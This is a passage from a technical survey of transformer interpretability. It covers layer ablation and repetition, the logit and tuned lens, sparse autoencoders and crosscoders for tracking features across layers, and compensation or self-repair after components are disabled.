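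Another experiment skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. So the late layers seem mainly to adjust the prediction for the current token, while the early ones produce results that later tokens can use. This agrees fairly well with the last two of Lad's stages.

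By Simon's standard, the second half of this model is closer to being a set of separate parts than the first half is. But its layers don't have separate jobs, since they all adjust the same prediction.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems, even though later steps need the results of earlier ones. They tested mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and questions that require combining more facts. This result is consistent with the finding that arithmetic depends on the order of layers, because a multiplication may need several layers in the right sequence even if a harder problem uses the same layers. The architecture doesn't seem to prevent a model from using more depth, since small transformers that the team trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps.

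What matters in a write also depends on its direction. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each write into a part along the current stream and a part at right angles to it:

x + Δ = (1 + α)x + Δ⊥

The part of a layer's write that lies along the stream only lengthens or shortens it, and the next sublayer's normalisation removes most of that effect. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, removing the part at right angles to the stream from every layer's attention writes raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points, and removing it from the MLP writes raised perplexity by millions. Removing the part along the stream was comparatively harmless. A network can therefore tolerate losing one layer's write and still depend on the combined effect of all the writes. Since late layers in Llama 3.1 write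 partly along the stream, some of what they add may be dispensable.

### How closely are neighbouring layers coupled?

A layer might still be tuned to the next one, so that its strongest outputs lie along the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) tested this in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For 1,000 passages of text, they computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in the layer's input to the resulting change in its output.

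They used this matrix to find the 64 output directions in which a layer responds most strongly, and compared them with the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and 64/4096, or about 0.016, for random sets in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The measured overlap was at or near the random level in all three models, and the paper concludes that there is "at most weak inter-layer coordination".

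This fits the swapping results, but the overlap is already low in OLMo before training, so it doesn't show that training keeps neighbouring layers apart. The measure covers only the strongest directions of whole layers, so it could miss a narrow channel between two heads. Wang's scores for individual pairs of heads were often far from chance, which suggests such channels exist. Csordás and colleagues also found a few pairs of layers with strong direct effects on each other, and these weren't always close together.

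Weak coupling between neighbours can also add up over many layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers, small changes at the input ended up in about 7 effective directions at the output, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. In OLMo, the number for the whole network fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it. The layers thus jointly determine which changes reach the output, though this is hard to see from any neighbouring pair.

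### Repeating blocks of layers

Perhaps a transformer's natural parts are blocks of several consecutive layers. The evidence for this comes mostly from hobbyists. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a modified Qwen2-72B that reached first place in mid-2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. The modified model repeated seven of the middle layers and left every weight unchanged. If the block were layers 15 to 21, for example, the model would run through layer 21, repeat layers 15 to 21, and then continue to layer 22.

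In a shorter post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng added that repeating a single layer or a slightly longer block did nothing, and that repeating a very long block made the model worse. Only blocks of about seven layers helped. Ng takes this as a sign that training creates circuits that work only when kept whole.

Other reports agree only in part. *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, another hobbyist's post, describes gains from repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B. On 50 questions per test, correct answers rose from 11 to 38 in logical deduction, from 24 to 32 in school mathematics and from 36 to 39 in programming. The first gain is too large to be sampling luck, though the other two could be. But the starting score in logical deduction was so low that the repeated layers may have fixed something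 simple, such as the format of the answers. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* tried 667 configurations on a small model and reports a gain from repeating just one layer.

Searching through many configurations can exaggerate the gain from the best one. If 667 configurations were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, the highest score would still be about three standard deviations above the average. A fair test would choose the block on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. Ng's result is stronger in this respect, because Ng chose the block using difficult mathematics questions and a test of emotional intelligence, then submitted the model to a leaderboard with other tests. Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), examines whether the first success was specific to Qwen2-72B and looks at newer models.

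Academic results on repeating layers are mixed too. Lad and colleagues ran each of five consecutive layers twice, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on, and some benchmark scores improved when those layers were 80 to 90% of the way through the model. Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 two or three times and never beat the unmodified model.

Even if the gains from repeating a block are real, they don't prove that the block is a natural unit. A second pass gives the model more computation, but it also pushes the stream away from the states that later layers normally receive. If the benefit grew with block length at first but the harm outweighed it in longer blocks, some intermediate length would work best wherever the block started. A sharper test would shift a successful block by one layer, keeping its length the same. The shift should remove most of the benefit if the block is a real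 unit, but little if only its length matters. Reported block lengths of one, three and seven layers in different models don't yet point to a common kind of unit.

### What an average can hide

A model that keeps 95% of its top predictions still changes 50,000 of them in a million tokens. If the changes were independent, a 50-token answer would have about an 8% chance of staying unchanged. Many of the changed answers would be just as good, but some would be wrong, and token-by-token agreement doesn't distinguish the two.

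Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. Many are the second half of a word or the only grammatical choice, and several layers may each supply enough information to get them right. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10,000, such as recalling an obscure date or refusing an unusual request, could disappear while the average score fell by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Because later layers can partly offset the loss of an earlier one, a small drop in the score doesn't mean that the deleted layer normally did little.

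Earlier work on pruning, which removes layers to reduce the computation a model needs, found such losses. Sun and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which pruned models did worse on factual questions and long answers, and retraining didn't repair the damage. Csordás and colleagues cite another, in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its MMLU score, a broad multiple-choice test, but made it worse at mathematics.

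Csordás and colleagues measured the largest effect of skipping each layer over all tokens and prompts, instead of the average, because they thought a model might use some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires them. But this maximum covers only the prompts in the experiment, and ten school mathematics problems can't reveal a layer that matters only for chemistry or for refusing a request. To find such a layer, one has to delete layers while running prompts that call for the behaviour, and count how often the behaviour still occurs.

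## Does a feature stay the same from one layer to the next?

The middle layers of Llama 2 remained useful when Sun and colleagues ran them in the wrong order, which suggests that these layers represent information in similar ways. People often explain this by saying that features persist in the residual stream. This claim can mean three things.

Saying that a feature stays the same from one layer to the next can mean three things. The weakest is that the information can still be recovered many layers later. A stronger claim is that the same direction carries it, so that a component in layer 30 could read it with the same input vector as a component in layer 10. Researchers who learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations may mean that the same dictionary entry stays active from layer to layer.

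A feature's value can remain available after it moves to a different axis. In the four-axis example, layer 3 copies the value on axis 2 to axis 4, and layer 4 then erases axis 2. The value is still available at the end, but someone who kept reading axis 2 would think the model had lost it. A feature can also seem to disappear when it hasn't moved. If a dictionary lists only the 32 strongest features at each layer, a feature drops off the list when enough others become stronger.

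### Reading the stream before the last layer

The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix U to the normalised stream partway through the model, is a simple test of whether directions keep their meaning:

logit lens(x(l)) = U · norm(x(l))

This is equivalent to zeroing out everything that later layers would add to the residual stream. If the directions that represent next tokens at the end of the model already represent them in the middle, the result should be a rough prediction of the next token. This happens in GPT-2, and the predictions get closer to the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

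Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method works badly on several other models. On a sample text, it produced nothing intelligible before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. It also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

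Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a separate translation for each layer:

tuned lens(x(l)) = logit lens(A(l) x(l) + b(l))

Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction, and left the model unchanged. The vector accounts for what later layers write on average, and the matrix can rotate and stretch the space. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, and had much less bias. When the researchers removed from the stream the directions that most influenced the tuned lens, the model's output tended to change disproportionately too, so the lens was using information that the model also uses.

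A lot of information about the next token is therefore available before the unembedding can read it. The need for A(l) is weaker evidence that features change direction, because A(l) can also learn a shortcut for later computation. Suppose a model represents the Eiffel Tower at layer 10 and uses this to retrieve "Paris" at layer 15. A(10) could map the Eiffel Tower direction onto the Paris direction even if both directions stay the same across layers.

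Belrose and colleagues also compared layers directly, using covariance matrices, which describe how the stream's coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With these removed, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with the distance between them. Translators trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a small loss, which was larger where the covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). These results suggest gradual drift, often with a sharper change at the last layer. But covariance also depends on which features are present and how strong they are, so these comparisons don't show how any one feature moves.

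### What makes a direction drift?

The skip connection copies the stream forward unchanged, so a feature keeps its direction unless a later layer writes to the stream. To move a feature of strength 1 from direction u to direction v, a layer has to write v − u. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the vector it writes has a length of 0.63.

Measured drift doesn't prove that a feature's old direction has stopped working, because a layer can leave that direction, u, in place and add a second vector w whenever the feature is present. If w is at right angles to u and 0.75 times as long, the sum u + w has a cosine of 0.8 with u. A researcher who estimated the feature's direction afresh at each layer would see the same drift as before, but a component that reads along u would still get the full value of 1 before normalisation.

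A feature's effective strength can change even when no layer modifies it, because the stream vector gets longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, its length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Since each sublayer reads a normalised copy, a feature that stays exactly as layer 5 wrote it reaches layer 41 at about a fifth of its original strength. Some component has to reinforce the feature for later layers to read it as clearly as earlier ones did.

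The stream as a whole changes slowly from layer to layer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found strong continuity even in its individual coordinates, which have no special status. The skip connection is enough to explain this, since adding a short vector to a long one leaves every coordinate close to its previous value. But that short vector can still replace one weak feature with another, so researchers have to separate the features before they can track them across layers.

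### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to describe each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The encoder turns the stream vector x into a much longer list of activations h, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Each position i in the list is one dictionary entry, h_i is its activation, and column i of W_dec, written d_i, is its direction. Training minimises

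‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i h_i ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activating many entries or activating them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the stream stores features in superposition, the entries should correspond roughly to features. Researchers work out what an entry represents by looking at the text that activates it.

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so entry 500 at layer 5 is unrelated to entry 500 at layer 6. To follow a feature across layers, they match entries whose directions have high cosine similarity.

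Close matches tend to keep their meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically written descriptions of matched entries in different layers. Their average similarity in GPT-2 was 0.68 for very close matches and 0.16 for poor ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. However, nearly all the very close matches in GPT-2 were entries for single tokens, mostly names such as "Cruz" and "Scott". This is good evidence that the direction for a word's identity can stay the same between layers, but weak evidence about more abstract features.

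A failed match is harder to interpret, because two dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of the same size trained with different sparsity settings. Depending on the size, 50 to 76% of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If the dictionaries for two layers differed this much because of their sparsity settings, about a quarter to a half of the features would seem to disappear between the layers even if the model had changed none of them.

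In some models, few features match from one layer to the next. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2 to 3% of entries matched an entry in the next layer, and 98% of the entries from layer 0 appeared in no more than three layers. Geneformer has skip connections too, so they evidently don't guarantee that a feature keeps a recognisable direction.

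### Where do a layer's features come from?

An entry that matches one in the previous layer may have arrived unchanged, or the current layer may have altered or strengthened it. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, tried to distinguish these cases in Gemma 2 2B. They compared each entry at a layer's output with the entries of three other dictionaries, trained on the previous layer's output, the attention output and the MLP output.

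If an entry resembles only something in the previous layer, the feature was probably carried over. If it also resembles something that the attention heads or the MLP wrote, the layer probably processed the feature. If it resembles only something that the attention heads or the MLP wrote, the feature is probably new. Laptev and colleagues then ran text through the model to see which of the matched predecessors were active along with the entry.

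After layer 18 of this 26-layer model, new features from the MLP became rarer and carried-over features became more common. But across the whole network, the largest group was features with no active predecessor. Laptev and colleagues suggest that these may result from sporadic activations or matching errors, so the method leaves much of the stream's content unexplained.

To test whether the matches were causal, they removed the matched predecessor and checked whether the entry switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so the cosine picks out something the model uses. When an entry had several active predecessors, removing only one weakened it less. In most of those cases, they had to remove all of the predecessors to switch it off.

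Laptev and colleagues also joined matches between neighbouring layers into chains that run through the whole model, and used these chains for steering. One chain for particle physics changes at layer 7. Its entry there has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP entry about data and measurements, but only 0.30 with its predecessor in the stream, which is about dark matter. From there on, the chain is more about measurement. At layer 17, another MLP entry shifts it towards gauge theory.

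The first and last entries in such a chain can be very different even if each entry is similar to the next. If each step has a cosine of 0.9 and turns in a new direction, the cosine between the first and last entries of a ten-step chain is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. For example, an entry for mentions of London at layer 12 leads back to earlier entries about fashion. Laptev and colleagues think the London entry retains some of that earlier meaning, because other researchers had found that steering strongly with it produced text about fashion and exhibitions. That explanation is reasonable in this case, but in general a chain doesn't establish that its first and last entries represent the same thing.

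### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for all layers at once. Alimaskina and colleagues used the same method to compare the parallel streams of hyper-connection models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a research update from Anthropic and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The encoder adds up contributions from every layer, and the decoder has a separate matrix for each layer:

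f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc(l) x(l) + b_enc)

x̂(l) = W_dec(l) f + b_dec(l)

loss = Σ_l ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i(l)‖

Each entry i has a single activation f_i per token, but a separate vector d_i(l) at each layer. The length of d_i(l) indicates how strongly the entry contributes at that layer, and the vector's direction can change from layer to layer.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two features that are present throughout layers L to L+4. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third feature that stays in the stream. Separate autoencoders would find 13 features: five copies of each original feature and three of the new one. A graph of their causes would need 14 arrows, ten of which would link a feature to its own copy in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would find three features, and the graph would need two arrows, one from each original feature to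 the new one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this simpler account probably differs from what the model does, because it skips the intermediate layers.

They then trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of dictionary entries, the crosscoder described the activations considerably better, so much of what the separate dictionaries contained must have been redundant. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

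Most entries were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. Some weakened sharply, but many remained substantial across most or all of the model. Each entry's direction was much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but it still drifted considerably, even between layers where the entry stayed strong. The amount of drift varied widely among entries.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that skip connections don't just relay these features. This seems right, because an untouched feature would weaken relative to a growing stream but wouldn't change direction. In a further experiment, they trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on what the MLP wrote back. Some entries appeared only before the MLP, some only after it, and some on both sides. For those on both sides, the directions before and after were only weakly correlated. The MLP seems to pass on many features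 without changing what they represent, but to write them in a different direction, which may be why their directions change between layers. If the original copy stays in place, this is the u + w case above.

### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, instead trained one ordinary autoencoder on the streams from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. An entry therefore has the same direction at every layer, but its activation can differ between layers. For the smallest Pythia model, whose stream has 512 dimensions, the main version had 32,768 entries and allowed 32 to be active at a time.

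They expected entries to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the stream preserves information. Over a large sample of text, most entries were active at several layers. But for a single token, an entry was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues took each entry's activations on a token and calculated the share at each layer. The variance of this distribution over layers is zero if all the activation is at one layer. For example, suppose an entry is active only at layer 4 for one token and only at layer 10 for another, with equal strength. The variance is zero for each token but 9 when the two tokens are pooled.

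Pooled over tokens, the average entry's variance was 54 to 88% of the total for all entries. The variance for a single token was only around 1 to 10% of the pooled figure. Lawson and colleagues describe the difference as about two orders of magnitude, though 10% is only one. For example, a 24-layer model whose activity is spread evenly over depth has a total variance of about 48. If an entry's pooled variance is 70% of that total, a single-token variance of 1% of the pooled figure corresponds to an entry equally active at about two neighbouring layers, and 10% to one equally active at about six.

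Lawson and colleagues then used the tuned lens to translate every layer's stream towards the final layer's basis before passing it to the autoencoder. If the whole space simply rotated with depth, this should have kept entries active across many more layers. For single tokens, entries were active across somewhat more layers, but the general pattern stayed the same.

Perhaps this is because the tuned lens has only one matrix per layer. In a 512-dimensional stream, a matrix can set new directions for only 512 independent features, which determine the directions of all the others. It couldn't align 32,768 entries that each drifted differently, and Lindsey and colleagues found that drift varied a great deal between features.

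The limit of 32 active entries may also make features seem to last for fewer layers than they do. The stream grows from layer to layer, so a feature that later layers leave unchanged could drop out of the top 32 while keeping the same direction. Lawson and colleagues mention both drift and the growing size of later writes as possible obstacles to following features with autoencoders.

### Two definitions of the same feature

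The two studies used different models, but part of their disagreement comes from what each method counts as the same feature.

| Method | What identifies a feature | What can vary with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | It is active on the same tokens | Its direction and typical strength |
| Multi-layer autoencoder | It has the same direction | Its activation on a given token |

Suppose a feature's direction turns steadily and, after ten layers, has a cosine of 0.5 with its starting direction. A crosscoder can represent the feature as one entry with a slightly different direction at each layer. A multi-layer autoencoder would probably need two or three entries, each active for some of the layers. Lindsey and colleagues would then see one lasting feature that drifts, while Lawson and colleagues would see several short-lived features in the same computation.

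Each method can also mislead. A crosscoder might merge two features that happen to occur on the same tokens, such as "this token is *Paris*" in early layers and "this is a French city" in later ones. Because an entry has only one activation per token for the whole model, a crosscoder also can't show that a feature appears at layer 4 for one token and at layer 10 for another. Lawson and colleagues began with this kind of design but abandoned it, partly for that reason.

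Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether crosscoder entries really represent many layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models and measured how evenly each entry was spread, using

coherence = (s_1 + … + s_8) / max(s_1, …, s_8)

which ranges from 1 for an entry confined to one layer to 8 for one spread evenly over all eight. With the lengths of the entry's decoder directions as the values s, the average in Pythia-410M was above 7. Demou and colleagues then hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and used the resulting change in the entry's activation instead. The average fell to about 2. An entry for digits, for instance, could have directions spread across most layers but take its activation from just one.

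This result shows that long decoder directions at eight layers aren't evidence that the eight layers jointly determine the feature. The feature could still exist at all eight layers rather than only two, because the encoder could then detect it at any one of them without reading the rest.

Demou and colleagues modified the crosscoder so that each entry's weights at different layers shared a common set of factors. They also hid random layers during training to make entries less dependent on any single layer. Together, the changes roughly doubled the second coherence score. A language model classified 1,195 to 3,319 of the 16,384 entries as representing a meaningful concept, compared with 128 to 405 in standard crosscoders.

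Depending more on many layers may not be what made the entries useful, though. In Pythia-410M, the version that shared factors but did not hide any layers still had a coherence of about 2, yet its entries were the best at classifying text, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 74. Hiding layers lowered this to 68, while separate autoencoders scored 65 and a standard crosscoder 47. Each main result comes from a single training run.

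### Features that several layers build together

Several layers may each write part of the same feature, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Suppose the MLPs in layers 6 and 7 both read "France" and "capital city" from the stream, and each writes part of a "Paris" feature, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. The layers run one after the other, but for this feature they work in parallel, because layer 7 doesn't need layer 6's result. A model with more layers than a computation has steps can easily divide the work like this.

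An autoencoder trained on one MLP's output would capture only that layer's part of a feature spread across several layers. Many crosscoder entries rise gradually over several layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but Lindsey and colleagues note that one layer could also create the feature and the next amplify it. In a simple case where layers 6 and 7 both write the feature and layer 7 contributes 0.4, deleting layer 6 would distinguish the two explanations. Layer 7 would still write 0.4 if the layers work in parallel, but nothing if it only amplifies what layer 6 wrote.

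A cross-layer transcoder is a tool for studying this. Each of its entries reads the stream before one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones (*CLT-Forge*, 2026). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two public transcoders of this kind, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Entries that didn't line up with a single neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder weight in later layers.

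That is weaker evidence for features built across layers than it may appear, because an entry that reads at the first of Llama's 16 layers and writes equally to all of them would already exceed 90%. The same pattern could arise if later MLPs respond to a feature that an earlier MLP has finished building, because the transcoder would attribute their output to the earlier layer.

### Do lasting features make layers more like modules?

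The tuned lens results suggest that features keep similar directions across nearby layers, since a translator trained for one layer works well on its neighbours, but that these directions change over longer distances. If the directions stay roughly the same, one can describe what a layer reads and writes without specifying its exact position. This would help explain why neighbouring middle layers can often be swapped.

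A feature that persists across layers doesn't give a layer a private interface, because any later layer could read it, though perhaps only one component ever does. Only an intervention can show which components use the feature.

Drift makes it harder to give a layer a single job. Some of what a layer writes apparently reinforces or rotates features that earlier layers produced. Describing layer 12 as the layer that recognises place names leaves out these changes, and removing the layer could disturb features unrelated to place names.

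Grouping layers into blocks doesn't obviously solve the problem. Lindsey and colleagues tried limiting each crosscoder entry to a window of consecutive layers. As they widened the window from one layer to the whole model, the loss improved at a fairly constant rate, and no width stood out as the natural number of layers for a feature to span.

Anyone who wants to change a feature therefore has to check its direction at the layer where they change it. If a feature's directions at layers 10 and 25 have a cosine of 0.5, adding a vector of length 1 along the layer 10 direction at layer 25 strengthens the feature by only 0.5. The rest of the vector, with a length of 0.87, is perpendicular to the feature's layer 25 direction and may change other features.

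## Why does the rest of the network often make up for a disabled part?

A language model that loses one of its middle layers still makes most of its original predictions. One possible reason is that later components change what they write, which offsets part of the loss. Researchers call this compensation, or self-repair. It makes ablations hard to interpret, because removing a component can have little effect on an answer even if the component contributed a lot to it.

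### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect on a token's logit is the part of the logit that comes straight from what the component writes to the residual stream. We calculate it by taking the dot product of that write with the token's unembedding vector, with the final normalisation's divisor fixed at its value from the intact run. The total effect is how far the logit falls when we ablate the component and rerun everything after it.

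The total effect ought to be at least as large as the direct effect. Ablation removes the component's own contribution, and it may also deprive later components of input they need. Compensation can make the total effect much smaller, as in this invented example:

| Component | Contribution to the logit, intact | Contribution with head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
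| A still later MLP | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Logit | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Head A has a direct effect of 2.0 but a total effect of 0.5. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define compensation as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Here the compensation is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. Head B accounts for 1.0 of this by adding more to the logit, and the MLP accounts for 0.5 by subtracting less from it.

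### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first known case of compensation in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

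Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared and write its earlier position to the stream. Other heads carry this information to the last token, where it changes the queries of three heads called name movers. They therefore attend to Mary instead of John, and copy her name to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from making very confident mistakes.

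Wang and colleagues then disabled all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed any clue about the right name. The gap between the logits fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a larger direct effect on the answer, and the researchers named the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured John.

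Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names on ordinary text with the whole network intact, so they are not just spares, as their name suggests. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names with that input too. Both groups apparently respond to the same signal, which the name movers, which mostly come earlier, remove once they have moved the name.

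This makes it difficult to assign a backup head a stable function. The head moves names in some contexts but not in others, depending on what earlier heads have written. "Moves names unless an earlier head has done so" may be true in every context, but it describes the head partly by what other components do.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains the network to work with parts missing. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

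They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer's attention sublayer at the last token by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effects of all the other layers again. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed considerably more to the model's top answer, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. Many late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the top answer, reduced it less.

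McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they admit that sometimes only one head grows and that the replacement is incomplete. When they ablated middle layers, the later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also fairly regular, and at layer 23 a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of its variation between prompts.

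The source of the compensation depended on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in the earlier layers, later attention sublayers accounted for more of the response. After an ablation at layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. The earliest layers had almost no direct effect but large total effects, because their writes affect the output mainly through later layers. For the last few layers, the direct and total effects were nearly equal, since few layers come after them.

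Compensation is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 barely changed what later layers wrote. They measured the change in each whole write, whereas compensation concerns only the part of the write along the direction that affects one token's logit. A write can change by a few per cent in length and still change a great deal along that direction.

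This robustness is an odd result of training, because no one ablates a model's layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can work without that component, but they didn't test this.

### Several partial causes

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation on ordinary text, not just on sentences written for an experiment. They ablated single heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using up to a million tokens, and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In every model, the rest of the network compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, though usually incompletely and by amounts that varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it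 on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

Researchers expected later heads and MLPs to cause nearly all of this compensation, but part of it came from normalisation. Pythia models run attention and MLPs side by side, so no head or MLP comes after the heads in the last layer. The model still compensated when those heads were disabled, and only the final normalisation could have caused that. A head that helps to predict a token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its write shortens the stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution to the logits grows.

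If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the logit of the correct token changes by

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has offset 38% of the loss, although no component has changed what it writes.

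Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but advise treating this as a rough indication. Some tokens gave extreme values, so they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. The size of the effect also depends on how the head is ablated. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

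Another part came from neurons that lower the logit of a token that an earlier head promotes, and lower it less when the head is gone. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that responds to it takes away 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect. The last MLP of Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the selected tokens, a single one offset at least a tenth of the direct effect of the head under study. But the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

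Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer reduces the draft's remaining error. Several heads could then do the same task, so a later head could correct the error left by ablating an earlier one. As one piece of evidence, Rushing and Nanda found that the direct effect of a head in GPT-2 medium shrank when they added the head's own output to its input, as if the task were already done. But induction heads and the heads they depend on don't seem to have substitutes. Rushing and Nanda conclude that compensation probably has no single explanation.

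### Does anything react to the damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, preprint, October 2026) argues for a single explanation. On this account, later components already respond to the part's output in the intact model, and many of them counteract it. Disabling the part changes their input, and they keep responding in the same way, without anything in the network detecting a failure.

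Ahmad and colleagues tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

Instead of only deleting the core, they set it to a range of values and expressed each value as a dose:

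dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value they give a core neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal activations on the two partner prompts, and Δ is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner prompt.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. On the true statement, setting the activation to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 3 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is a dose of −4, far outside the neuron's normal range. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the signal it was supposed to remove.

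Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution E of individual directions in later layers, each written by an MLP neuron or by part of a layer's output. E is how far the model's preference for the right answer falls when one gives that direction the strength it would have on the partner prompt, with the core held at the chosen dose. For most of these directions, E followed a line:

E = own + γ × dose

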